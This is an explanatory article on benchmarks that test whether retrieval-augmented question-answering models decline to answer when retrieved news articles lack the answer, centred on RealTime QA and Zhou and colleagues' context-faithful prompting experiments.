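# Testing whether question-answering models abstain when retrieved news does not contain the answer

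## What the test asks of a model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model answers a question with those documents in its prompt. The documents can supply information missing from the model's training data, which stops at some date and leaves out a great deal. When the fetched documents don't contain the answer, the model should abstain, that is, decline to answer for lack of evidence, but it often answers anyway. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking questions about recent news, including some whose answers are not in the fetched documents.

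### Two places an answer can come from

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. A user asks a question. The search step turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with vectors computed beforehand for every document in a collection, in their case 21 million passages of 100 words from the Wikipedia of December 2018. It returns the handful whose vectors match best. The system then joins the retrieved text to the question, and the language model generates an answer from the two together. The retrieved text in the prompt is the context. In symbols, the probability of an answer is roughly

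p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y the answer, and z runs over the retrieved passages. Each passage has a weight for how well it matched the question, and the formula adds up, with those weights, the chance that the model writes y given that passage. The weights only compare passages with one another, so some passage comes out on top even when all of them are useless. Many later systems drop the weighting and put several documents into one prompt, but the search step still returns its best matches, good or bad.

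The other source of answers is parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can recall without any document. The name refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, when Lewis and colleagues removed the search step and gave the language model the words "The Sun", it completed them to "The Sun Also Rises", the title of Hemingway's novel. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to move information from one source to the other, by training retrieved information into an added memory that the model can use later without a search.

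A finished answer does not show which source it came from. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. They present this as an advantage, since a system that can only copy phrases from the passages would score zero. That is true if only the number of right answers counts, but their system had no option to decline, so about 88% of its replies in those cases counted as wrong.

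*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of the problem. The only fact in the context is that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, Washington, and the question is whether he is the founder of Microsoft. The expected reply is "I don't know", but GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answered yes.

"Yes" is the true answer to the question about Bill Gates and Microsoft, so a reader may wonder why it counts as a failure. Zhou and colleagues reply that in some tasks, such as extracting facts from a text, the task is to report what the text supports. They also point out that what a model has memorized goes out of date. In a companion example, the context names Elon Musk as the chief executive of Twitter, but GPT-3.5 still answered Jack Dorsey. A model that falls back on memory will be right about Microsoft and wrong about Twitter, and the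 user has no way to tell which answer to trust. The objection still has some force, because somebody who asks a general assistant about Bill Gates probably wants to hear "yes". The better reply depends on whether the system is supposed to give an answer or to give an answer that its documents support. The tests are designed for the second purpose. "I don't know" is therefore slightly misleading, since the model should convey that the answer does not follow from these documents.

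### Kinds of unanswerable question

A question can lack an answer for different reasons. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) objected that earlier work treated all such questions as one kind, although a system might need to handle them differently. There are good examples of the differences in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, for which Asai and Choi (2020) examined hundreds of unanswerable questions by hand, and in *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues' (2024) survey of abstention in language models.

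| Why there is no answer | Example | What would help | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context lacks it | How many stamps did the USSR produce in 1938? The search returned a general article on Soviet stamps; a different Wikipedia article gives the number, 97. | Better documents | Asai and Choi |
| The premise is false | Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008? None did, because the studio moved the sixth film to 2009. | Correcting the question | Asai and Choi |
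| Nobody knows | What will be the fastest form of transportation in 2050? | Nothing, for now | Wen and colleagues |
| The wording is ambiguous | Who sings "Now That We Found Love"? More than one act recorded it. | Asking the user which is meant | Wen and colleagues |

The news tests concern the first row, where the question is sound and the answer exists somewhere, but the fetched documents do not contain it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets on abstaining, distinguishes this case from the third row. A question whose context lacks details becomes answerable once someone supplies them, but no added context can make a question without a known answer answerable. The paper also lists subjective questions and "stale" ones, about events more recent than the model's training, and warns that its categories overlap. Any question about last week's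 news is stale for a model without search, while a model with search may be able to answer it, depending on what the search returns.

Questions that nobody can answer need a different test, and there are collections of them for that purpose. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) gathered 2,858 candidates from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that all three annotators, working separately, judged unanswerable. A model can often recognize such a question from its wording alone, but that is of little use when an ordinary question is paired with a document that doesn't contain the answer.

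A test that mixes different kinds of unanswerable questions can give a good score to a model that merely recognizes odd questions. Asai and Choi sampled 450 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions. Of these, 51% were sound questions paired with a document in which no single paragraph answered them, 38% were ill-formed or too ambiguous, 3% had a false premise, and 8% were annotators' mistakes. A question-answering model misjudged whether there was an answer for 7.2% of the ill-formed questions, but for 24.1% of the simple factual questions whose document lacked the answer. A classifier that was given only the question did almost as well on the ill-formed ones, with 8.5% errors, but got 33.9% of the factual ones wrong. In one error on an ordinary question, the model was asked who sang "Angel of My Life", given a document about Billy Joel's song "My Life", and extracted "Billy Joel" with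 high confidence.

### From the reject option to SQuAD 2.0

Letting a machine decline to answer is a much older idea than language models. In machine learning it is called the reject option, and the usual starting point is Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. A classifier computes a probability for each class an input might belong to. Chow's rule is to reject the input when the highest probability is below 1 − t, where t is a threshold that the designer chooses. With t = 0.1, the classifier assigns a class only when its probability is at least 90%. A larger t means fewer rejections and more errors. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate. Rejection is worthwhile when it does much less harm than a mistake, and *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of ordering another medical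 test and passing a caller on to a human agent.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right output from the input, for instance because the input leaves out something that matters. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data. A failed search resembles ambiguity rejection, since the document with the answer is missing. The fit is not exact, because Chow's rule depends on how likely an answer is to be right, while the abstention test depends on whether the context supports it. In the Gates example, a model can be nearly certain of "yes", and rightly so. It would then answer under Chow's rule, but the test would mark that answer wrong. The two criteria agree only when the model has no source for the answer besides the documents.

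The criterion that the text must support the answer came from reading comprehension, the task of answering questions about a given text. At first, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contained only questions that the accompanying paragraph answered. A system could pick the phrase that looked most related without checking whether the paragraph implied it. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) therefore added 53,775 unanswerable questions to create SQuAD 2.0. They paid crowdworkers to read a paragraph and write up to five questions that it did not answer. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty,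 which makes the Bald Eagle Protection Act a plausible but wrong answer. Systems at the time did much worse on SQuAD 2.0 than on the original.

The problem is that the workers could see the text while they wrote the questions. Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, sorted the unanswerable questions attached to 50 random passages from each of the three datasets. Of the 230 from SQuAD 2.0, about 21% were "entity salad", nonsensical combinations of names that were either taken from the passage or invented, and another 21% asserted something the passage contradicted. Only 16% asked for information the passage could plausibly have contained but did not. That share was 71% in QuAC, a dataset of dialogues in which the questioner could not see the text. Yatskar concluded that SQuAD 2.0 concentrates on "questions of extreme confusion".

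One person sorted these small samples, but the results agree reasonably well with what Rajpurkar and colleagues found when they inspected 100 of their own questions. In 69%, the worker had produced the question with a twist such as a negation, an antonym, or a swapped name or date. In 24%, the paragraph did not imply any answer. People who type a question into a search box do not write questions this way, because they have not read the page yet.

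Results from Asai and Choi also suggest that the two tasks differ. Given the document, the models they compared judged correctly whether a question had an answer 94.1% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, but only 82.5% of the time on Natural Questions and 79.4% on TyDi QA. TyDi QA consists of questions in 11 languages by people who wanted to know the answer. Asai and Choi used a different model for each dataset, and the documents in SQuAD 2.0 are far shorter, so the way people wrote the questions does not explain the whole gap. Still, a high score on SQuAD 2.0 is weak evidence that a model will notice a failed search. Yatskar described the datasets as complementary and did not offer the analysis as a criticism. Zhou and colleagues, however, set SQuAD 2.0 aside as a poor match for their problem and built a test from news questions.

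### Why fresh news, and why both kinds of item

Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which events are largely absent from its training data. If a question is about a later event, parametric knowledge cannot supply the answer, so a correct reply has to come from the context or from luck. When the context does not help either, the model has no true answer in memory to hold back, unlike in the Gates example, and abstaining is right by both Chow's criterion and the criterion of support. News quizzes are a convenient source of such questions, and Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) collect them every week in *REALTIME QA*. However, they estimate that about 12% of the questions need no recent information, such as one about the year Internet Explorer first appeared, prompted by news of its retirement. The other questions also become answerable from memory once a model's training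 data includes the news they cover.

A test also needs answerable items, questions whose context does contain the answer. Without them, a program that always prints "I don't know" would get a perfect score. With only answerable items, a model would not be penalized for never abstaining. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore made the test portion of SQuAD 2.0 about half answerable and half unanswerable. It makes sense to report the two halves separately, as the share of answerable items that the model answers correctly and the share of unanswerable items on which it abstains. Wen and colleagues report that training a model on examples of abstaining can lead to over-abstention, in which it declines questions it could have answered. Mixing the items is not enough if a model can tell from the question alone whether the context contains the answer. On Natural Questions, the classifier that saw no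 document distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 72.7% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for always guessing the more common label.

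## News quizzes as a source of questions

News websites publish weekly quizzes about current events. Kasai and colleagues built RealTime QA from these quizzes, so they had new questions every week without writing any themselves. They used it to test whether systems could answer questions about the present, and gave no credit for abstaining. The collection is useful for testing abstention because its document searches often failed, leaving valid questions paired with documents that did not answer them.

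### From a quiz to a prompt

Each week, the researchers looked up the latest quizzes from CNN, USA Today and the British magazine The Week, and a script extracted the multiple-choice questions, about ten per site. They posted the questions on their website at 3 am GMT on Saturday, and anyone could submit a system's answers until the next set appeared. They also ran each question as a Google search, limited to articles from the same three outlets, and shared the top ten results with their publication dates.

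Their own systems used the top five articles from the search. The best was GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Its prompt contained the date, title and first two paragraphs of each article, followed by the question and its date. About 10% of the time the search returned fewer than five articles, and passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia filled the remaining places.

GPT-3 did not answer by writing a letter such as "B". Instead, the researchers computed the probability that the model assigned to the text of each choice. For a choice c made up of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the score was

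score(c) = (1/n) · Σ log p(cᵢ | prompt, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens. Dividing by n stops long choices from losing just because they have more tokens. The choice with the highest score became the answer. Some choice always comes out on top, so a system of this kind cannot abstain, however useless the articles are.

The results below cover 1,470 questions from the first year, June 17, 2022 to June 2, 2023. In the last column, GPT-3 had to write the answer itself, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly.

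| What GPT-3 received | Original choices | One choice replaced by "none of the above" | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five news articles found by Google | 66.5% | 58.4% | 34.6% |
| Five Wikipedia passages from 2018 | 43.9% | 35.8% | 13.3% |
| No documents | 44.9% | 34.1% | 15.3% |

News articles raised GPT-3's accuracy by more than 20 points, while the old Wikipedia passages made almost no difference. GPT-3 could therefore use new information when the search supplied it. Without documents, it still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. Some questions needed no recent information, and on the others, background knowledge presumably helped it rule out some wrong choices.

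The researchers also answered 300 of the questions themselves using Google and got 96.7% right, so the answers were almost always easy to find. The comparison with GPT-3 is a little unfair, though, because a person can rephrase a search and read whole articles, while GPT-3 had only the openings of five articles from a single search.

In the "none of the above" version, the new option replaced a randomly selected choice, so with four choices it was correct about a quarter of the time. GPT-3 with search scored 8 points lower on this version. Kasai and colleagues took this as a sign that the model handles uncertainty badly, but choosing "none of the above" asserts that all the other choices are wrong, which is different from abstaining. Someone without evidence has no more reason to pick it than any other choice. Part of the drop may also come from the scoring, which depends on how probable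 the words "none of the above" are after a set of news articles.

### Where the errors came from

For the first six weeks, the researchers went through GPT-3's written answers by hand. They judged 52% correct and put 34% down to retrieval errors, where the search had not found the right information, and 13% to reading errors. More than 70% of the mistakes therefore began with the search. (Exact matching accepted only 28.7% of the answers from those weeks, so it rejected many that a person would accept.)

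Retrieval errors produce unanswerable items naturally, when a search engine returns articles that do not contain the answer to a quiz question. The question itself is sound, because somebody wrote it for a general audience and its answer is known. The quiz writers did not see the search results, so their questions have none of the artificial twists that crowdworkers put into SQuAD 2.0. Zhou and colleagues could therefore later relabel some of the quiz questions and use them to test abstaining.

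The 34% is only a rough estimate of how many questions had no answer in the context. It covers only the questions that GPT-3 got wrong, so it leaves out any that GPT-3 answered correctly from memory or by luck when the articles didn't help. The prompt also contained only the first two paragraphs of each article, so the answer could appear later in an article and be missing from the context.

### The temporal gap

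A search can fail because the documents it returns predate the event in the question, a problem known as a temporal gap. One quiz question from July 8, 2022, asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The expected answer was Boris Johnson, the British prime minister. The search returned five articles about resignations. Two, from August 2021, were about Andrew Cuomo, then the governor of New York. The others were about a county supervisor and two university presidents, and the oldest was from 2016. GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo".

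The prompt contained enough information to rule out Cuomo. The question had a date and the words "this week", and the articles about Cuomo were dated eleven months earlier. None of the five articles could report a resignation from that week, so a careful reader would have abstained. Cuomo was not a head of state either. Quiz writers don't always use such terms precisely, and strictly speaking Johnson wasn't one either, since Britain's head of state was the Queen. A very literal reader would therefore have had a second reason to abstain.

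Another question, from June 2022, asked what the IRS, the US tax agency, had announced it would do that week. The answer was to finish processing its backlog of 2021 tax returns. The search found a January article about the IRS starting to process 2021 returns on January 24, and GPT-3 gave that as the answer in late June. The January article is a near-miss document, which is on the topic of the question but does not contain the answer. It is particularly difficult because it concerns the same agency and the same tax returns, and the date is the main sign that it is about something else.

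The documents were much less relevant when the question was which country's government had just called the country "bankrupt". The search matched the word and returned articles about a gun manufacturer, American hotels, Colorado farmers and a "morally bankrupt" immigration policy, among others. GPT-3 answered Venezuela, but the correct answer was Sri Lanka. Nothing in the excerpts that Kasai and colleagues print points to Venezuela, so the answer probably came from parametric knowledge.

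Old articles did not always mislead the model. One question from June 2022 was which age group in the US had started getting Covid-19 vaccinations that week. GPT-3 received one article from the day before and four from 2021, including one about vaccines for children aged 5 to 11. It correctly answered "children under 5". One current article was enough in this case, while the model had none in the three failures above.

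Adding dates to the prompt helped only a little. Over the first six weeks, GPT-3 with search scored 69.3% when both the articles and the question had dates and 65.9% when neither did, a difference of about six questions out of roughly 180. In the "none of the above" version, the prompt without dates did slightly better, at 61.5% against 59.8%.

Kasai and colleagues decided against the obvious remedy of limiting the search to recent articles, which the paid version of Google's service allowed, for two reasons. Some quiz questions are about the past, and an older article may well answer them. For example, a forecast of hot weather prompted a question about the hottest temperature ever recorded in the UK. The right range of dates also varies, because a question about this year needs a longer range than a question about this week.

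A filter can remove the articles about Cuomo but cannot supply one about Johnson. Without any documents, GPT-3 answered the same question with Shinzo Abe, who had resigned as prime minister of Japan in 2020. Filtering could therefore replace one outdated answer with another unless the model can also abstain.

The timing of the search matters too. Kasai and colleagues repeated the searches at different times after posting the questions. GPT-3's accuracy stayed level or rose for about 24 hours and then fell substantially. They suggest that the search at first picks up more recent articles, which helps, but that the results later suffer from temporal gaps. Presumably the later results are too new, because newer stories push out the ones from the week of the quiz. Whatever the cause, a question that can be answered from Saturday's search results may not be answerable from Tuesday's. A test that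 labels questions as answerable or unanswerable has to store the retrieved documents with them, because a new search could make the labels wrong.

### Later sources of questions

RealTime QA's updates ended in January 2024, according to *UnSeenTimeQA* (2024), and *NeoQA* (2025) dates the last questions to January 12. The news sites kept publishing quizzes, and *NeoQA* collected 660 more questions, dated January to September 2024, from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Other work reuses the old questions. *RetrievalQA* (Zhang, Fang and Chen, 2024), for example, uses 397 from RealTime QA's last few months to test whether models recognize that they need to search.

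Several groups have since found other ways to get time-sensitive questions. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a fixed list of questions whose answers are kept up to date. In *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025), language models write questions from the latest news. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents RT-QA, in which each question comes with a program that looks up the answer.

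| Collection | How the questions are made | How it stays current |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Researchers and freelancers wrote 600 questions. The answers to some never change, others change slowly or quickly, and some questions have a false premise. | The questions stay the same and people revise the answers. |
| OKBench | GPT-4.1 writes five questions, each with four choices, from every article of the past 24 hours. | Anyone can generate a new set of about 2,000 questions at any time, for about $4. |
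| LiveNewsBench | GPT-5.1 writes questions that require combining several articles about one event. | The researchers promise a new set every quarter. The first had 340 test questions. |
| RT-QA | An AI agent drafts questions about frequently updated websites. People check them and write harder variants, for a total of 320 in Chinese. | The program fetches the current answer from the website during the test. |

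None of the four has items on which abstaining is the correct response.

FreshQA comes closest because it includes false-premise questions, such as "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" Djokovic's vaccination status kept him out of that tournament. A model gets credit only if it points out the false premise, so "I don't know" counts as wrong. The other questions require a definite answer. When Vu and colleagues tested models without search in April 2023, GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the questions with fast-changing answers, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. GPT-4's knowledge cutoff was September 2021, so declining was often sensible, but it earned no credit.

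In October 2024, Vu and colleagues promised weekly updates in their FreshLLMs repository, and a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a version from May 6, 2025. However, updating the answers does not make the questions new, and many answers rarely change. Without internet access, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of FreshQA questions correctly, but only 20.5% of LiveNewsBench questions.

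Zhang, McKeown and Muresan take events from Wikipedia's current-events pages and collect articles from about 100 news outlets, dated from three days before each event to eleven days after it. GPT-5.1 writes a question and an answer, then answers the question again from the same articles. The researchers discard the pair if the two answers disagree or if the model replies, the second time, that the articles do not determine the answer. Discarding undetermined questions makes sense for a test of search, since such a question may be a bad one. It also means that every remaining question has an answer in its source articles.

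The models in the test then search for themselves, with up to five searches and five page visits. Because the context is not fixed, nobody can label it in advance as sufficient or insufficient. A model that fails to find an answer because it searched badly should still abstain. The grading has a separate label for questions that a model did not attempt, but the main score is accuracy, which treats them the same as wrong answers.

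Models can also answer some fresh questions by making informed guesses. One question in LiveNewsBench asked which US agency had attacked a dock in Venezuela. Several models without internet access correctly guessed the CIA, based on its history of covert operations abroad. They should have abstained under the criterion that the documents must support the answer.

OKBench has no "I don't know" option either, but it would be the easiest of the four to turn into an abstention test because its pipeline records the article each question came from. Li and colleagues tested models with no documents, with the source article, and with the results of a search over the past one, five or ten days of news. When the search doesn't return the source article, the question could serve as an unanswerable item, but someone would have to check it first because another outlet's report on the same event may contain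 the answer.

The search method would affect how many questions are paired with news that lacks the answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 90.5% of the questions correctly when given the top result from BM25, which matches words. With the top result from DPR, which compares vectors, it answered 66.3% correctly, and this fell to 57.5% when the search covered ten days of news. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of the questions to be clear. One of the rejected questions was "When was George Foreman born?", which can be answered without recent news.

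RT-QA counts a reply without a definite answer as wrong. Some of its questions have a negative answer, which is easy to confuse with abstaining. One question is whether the National Centre for the Performing Arts in Beijing has any performances tomorrow, and on some days the correct answer is that it has none. A model that merely failed to find the schedule has no grounds for giving that answer.

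The program that supplies the correct answer may have the same problem. In the version that Zhou, Gao and colleagues print, the program looks for links with tomorrow's date and reports that there are no performances if it finds none. It could also find none because the website has changed its layout. The paper shows the program's output from two consecutive days. Both give tomorrow's date as November 1, 2025, but one lists no performances and the other lists three, which may be a misprint.

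The RT-QA results also suggest that systems that run their own searches still confuse dates. One question, from January 2026, asked which exhibitions were opening "this month" at the museum of a city where an institute had opened in October 2025. The model correctly identified the city as Shenzhen but then searched for exhibitions opening in October 2025, an error Zhou, Gao and colleagues call temporal confusion. GPT-3 had received outdated articles from a single search, whereas this model used the wrong month in its own query. Instructions about handling dates raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, from 16.0% to 30.6%.

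The best model in the main test, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, averaged 46.5% over six days in January 2026. Zhou, Gao and colleagues attribute 45% of all failures to poor searching or incomplete reading of the pages, and another 15% to made-up answers, which models often gave when their searches had failed. In those cases, abstaining would have been better for the user but would not have changed the model's score.

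## A balanced test built from RealTime QA

RealTime QA gives no credit for abstaining, but adding an extra answer choice and new labels turns it into an abstention test. Zhou and colleagues did this in *Context-faithful Prompting* to test whether the wording of a prompt affects how often a model abstains. Their set has 113 news questions, 63 that the retrieved documents answer and 50 that they don't. The wording had a very large effect on GPT-3.5, but which wording works best is much less certain, partly because the set is so small.

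### Relabelling the quiz questions

The questions come from the first six weeks of RealTime QA, which Kasai and colleagues ran from June 17 to July 22, 2022. Zhou and colleagues added "I don't know" to every list of choices and checked whether the retrieved documents answered the question. If they did, the quiz's own answer remained the correct choice. Otherwise, "I don't know" became the correct choice, and a model got no credit for picking the quiz's answer from memory or by luck, even though that answer was still listed and true.

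GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, with 175 billion parameters) suited this test because its training data ended in 2021. Zhou and colleagues randomly picked three questions from 2023 as demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt before the real question.

Zhou and colleagues do not explain why the set includes only 113 of the roughly 180 questions from those six weeks. If they left out doubtful cases, the remaining questions would be easier than those a search system receives in practice.

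### How the model picks a choice

As in RealTime QA, GPT-3.5 does not write out an answer, and the choice whose text it finds most probable counts as its answer. The code that Zhou and colleagues released uses the same sum of log probabilities as the RealTime QA score, here called s(c), but does not divide it by the number of tokens. It then turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(c′))

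The sum in the denominator runs over all the choices, including "I don't know".

Suppose the model gives one country a probability of 0.30, three other countries 0.05 each and "I don't know" 0.15. These add up to 0.60, and the rest belongs to texts not on the list. Dividing by 0.60 gives 0.50 for the first country and 0.25 for "I don't know". The first country wins either way, but the division matters because Zhou and colleagues also use the probability of "I don't know" as the model's estimate of how likely it is that the documents lack the answer.

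Zhou and colleagues tried a correction for length but dropped it after getting worse results. "I don't know" is therefore at some disadvantage against a one-word choice such as the name of a country. The effect is probably small, because once a model has started a phrase from the list, the rest is easy to predict.

### Five ways to ask the same question

One quiz question was which African country the British runner Mo Farah had said he was trafficked from. The choices were Somaliland, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Somalia and "I don't know". The context was a short biography of Tara Connolly, a gas campaigner at Global Witness, who had evidently written a commentary that the search turned up. The biography mentioned neither Farah nor any African country, so the correct choice was "I don't know".

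Zhou and colleagues asked the model each question with five different prompts. The base prompt contains only the context, the question and the choices, and the other four add a few words to it. The last two columns of the table give GPT-3.5's unanswerable accuracy, the share of unanswerable items on which it chose "I don't know".

| Prompt | Words added to the base prompt | Choice on the Farah question | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
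|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Somalia | 30.6% | 73.5% |
| Attributed | "based on the given text", after the question | Somalia | 65.3% | 81.6% |
| Instructed | A one-sentence instruction, before the context | Somaliland | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Opinion-based | "Bob said", before the context, and "in Bob's opinion", after the question | I don't know | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| Combined | The instruction and both phrases about Bob | I don't know | 87.8% | 89.8% |

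Bob is an invented narrator. Zhou and colleagues reason that a factual question usually has one right answer, which people can often give from memory without looking at the text. Opinions differ, so reporting Bob's opinion requires reading what Bob said. They add that a statement often doesn't reveal what its speaker thinks about other matters, which makes "I don't know" a more natural reply. In the Farah example, Bob describes Tara Connolly's career and expresses no view about Farah.

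But if questions about opinions make "I don't know" more natural in general, the model might also choose it when the documents contain the answer. GPT-3.5 did not do this, but a smaller model may have.

The success of the instructed prompt is harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues generated the instruction with automatic prompt engineering, in which a language model proposes instructions based on a few questions with the desired outputs, and the instruction that performs best on a separate group of questions is selected. The one selected for this set was "answer a question based on the provided input-output pairs". It mentions neither the documents nor abstaining, and without demonstrations the prompt contains no input-output pairs. Even so, it raised unanswerable accuracy from 30.6% to 81.6%. Perhaps the words "based on the provided" were enough to direct the model to the text. An explicit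 request to abstain was not necessary, since none of the five prompts explains when to choose "I don't know".

### What GPT-3.5 gained

With the base prompt and no demonstrations, GPT-3.5 picked a definite answer for more than two thirds of the unanswerable items, although "I don't know" was always one of the choices. With the combined prompt, it did so for about one in eight. Its accuracy on answerable items was 100% under all five prompts, with and without demonstrations, so it abstained more often without losing any correct answers.

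Demonstrations helped the base prompt most, raising its score from 30.6% to 73.5%. They also narrowed the gap between the base and combined prompts to 16.3 points, or eight questions.

The model's estimates of whether the documents contained the answer also improved. Zhou and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability of "I don't know" and the truth, which is 1 for an unanswerable item and 0 for an answerable one. Lower scores are better. In the example above, a probability of 0.25 on an unanswerable item gives a squared difference of (1 − 0.25)², or about 0.56. Expressed as percentages, the scores without demonstrations were 29.4 for the base prompt and 5.2 for the combined prompt. Demonstrations lowered them to 11.2 and 3.4. A constant estimate of 50% would score 25, so GPT-3.5's estimates with the base prompt and no demonstrations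 were worse than giving 50% every time.

A perfect score on the answerable items means that these items were too easy to reveal much. The model only had to recognize the answer in a short list, so a prompt could make it noticeably more hesitant without lowering accuracy, as long as the right choice still ranked first. Zhou and colleagues report a somewhat harder check from another experiment, in which GPT-3.5 wrote its own answers to questions from Natural Questions with the original passages in the prompt. Its replies contained the right answer 92.1% of the time with the base prompt and 90.5% with the combined one. The loss is small, but the experiment had no "I don't know" option and included only questions that the model could already answer from memory.

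The ranking of the prompts is also less certain than it appears in the table. Zhou and colleagues call the opinion-based prompt second best, at 83.3% without demonstrations against 81.6% for the instructed prompt. These percentages match 40 correct abstentions out of 48 and 40 out of 49, so the two prompts apparently differ only because one item is missing from the opinion-based prompt's count. With demonstrations, the opinion-based prompt was ahead by one question.

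A different test, with 2,773 questions, provides better evidence for the phrases about Bob. Zhou and colleagues replaced the answer in each passage with a false one and wanted the model to give the replacement. One passage named "Bosco" instead of Lady Gaga as the star of the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" with the base, attributed and instructed prompts, and "Bosco" with the two that mention Bob. Among replies that contained either the original or the replacement answer, the share with the original fell from 35.2% with the base prompt to 17.7% with the instructed prompt and 11.0% with the opinion-based one. So the framing does seem to direct GPT-3.5 to the text. But every passage in this test contains an answer, so the test doesn't measure whether the model notices when a passage doesn't answer the question.

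### Why smaller models did not benefit in the same way

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test without demonstrations on three smaller OpenAI models, with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Their Brier scores with the opinion-based prompt were about the same as with the base prompt, or worse. The other prompts did not help consistently either.

They attribute this to small models' weaker reading comprehension, which leaves the models uncertain about many questions, including ones that the documents answer. The opinion-based prompt makes "I don't know" more likely in these uncertain cases, which is right for the unanswerable questions but wrong for the answerable ones. They suggest that small models may need further training, or to have their probabilities adjusted, before they can abstain well.

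The comparison between model sizes is flawed because the released code limits prompts for the smaller models to 2,048 tokens, half the limit for GPT-3.5, and skips any item that is too long. Prompts contain several news articles, so the code may well have skipped many items for the smaller models that it gave to GPT-3.5.

The results for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, fit the explanation better. Without demonstrations, changing the prompt raised its unanswerable accuracy from 14.3% to 36.7%. With demonstrations, the change raised it from 69.4% to 91.8% but lowered answerable accuracy from 56.5% to 43.5%, which amounts to 11 more correct abstentions and 8 fewer correct answers. The model abstained more often but did not become much better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

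Llama-2-7B correctly abstained on 91.8% of the unanswerable questions, a higher rate than GPT-3.5 ever reached, but it answered fewer than half of the answerable ones. A test with only unanswerable questions would have wrongly ranked it above GPT-3.5.

### Weak points in the design

The published percentages do not fit a set with 50 unanswerable items. For example, 15 out of 49 is 30.6%, but no whole number out of 50 gives that figure. Zhou and colleagues mention that some items exceeded GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens and dropped out. Length can't be the whole explanation, however. Judging by the overall accuracies, about 108 items counted without demonstrations and 110 or 111 with them, although demonstrations make every prompt longer. The released code also skips an item when requests to OpenAI's service fail repeatedly, which might account for the difference. A few missing items would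 hardly matter in a set of thousands, but here a single item moves unanswerable accuracy by about two points. (The margins of error come up again in the section on scoring.)

The questions are all in English, come from three news sites and cover one summer. Even GPT-3.5 may have been trained on the answers to the few that need no recent news, and later models could have been trained on the answers to most of the others.

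Every item is multiple-choice, and the code always lists "I don't know" last. A model's tendency to pick or avoid the last option would therefore look like caution or recklessness. Shuffling the choices would have separated the effect of position from that of content. The list also makes abstaining an explicit option, which an ordinary user's question doesn't do.

The answerable and unanswerable items are also different questions. The search may have failed more often on obscure stories or oddly worded questions, in which case a model could do well by recognizing such questions. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing each question with two contexts, one sufficient and one insufficient, so that a model has to change its response when only the documents change.

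Finally, Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the unanswerable items have near-miss documents, like the January article about the IRS, and how many have irrelevant ones, like Tara Connolly's biography. It should be much easier to notice that a biography of a gas campaigner doesn't answer a question about Mo Farah than to notice that an article about the right tax returns is five months too old. A score of 87.8% could therefore combine very different scores on the two kinds of item.

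### Later results on the same questions

Other researchers have since used the set, usually calling it simply RealtimeQA, to test methods for making models follow the documents they are given. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as six questions from the first week of 2022, half of them answerable, but its experiments evidently used the full set of 113. Almost all of its scores match a whole number of questions out of 113 (67.3%, for instance, is 76 of 113), whereas accuracy on six questions could only move in steps of 16.7 points.

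Their method, also called FaithfulRAG, has the model write down facts about the question from its training, then finds the parts of the context closest to those facts. The model drafts an answer from these parts and adds the rest of the context if the parts seem unreliable or incomplete. They compared it with other methods, including two of Zhou and colleagues' prompts. The table shows overall accuracy.

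| Model | No documents | Documents | Documents, attributed prompt | Documents, opinion-based prompt with instruction | FaithfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 67.3% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% | 78.7% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.2% | 52.2% | 52.2% | 51.3% | 77.0% |
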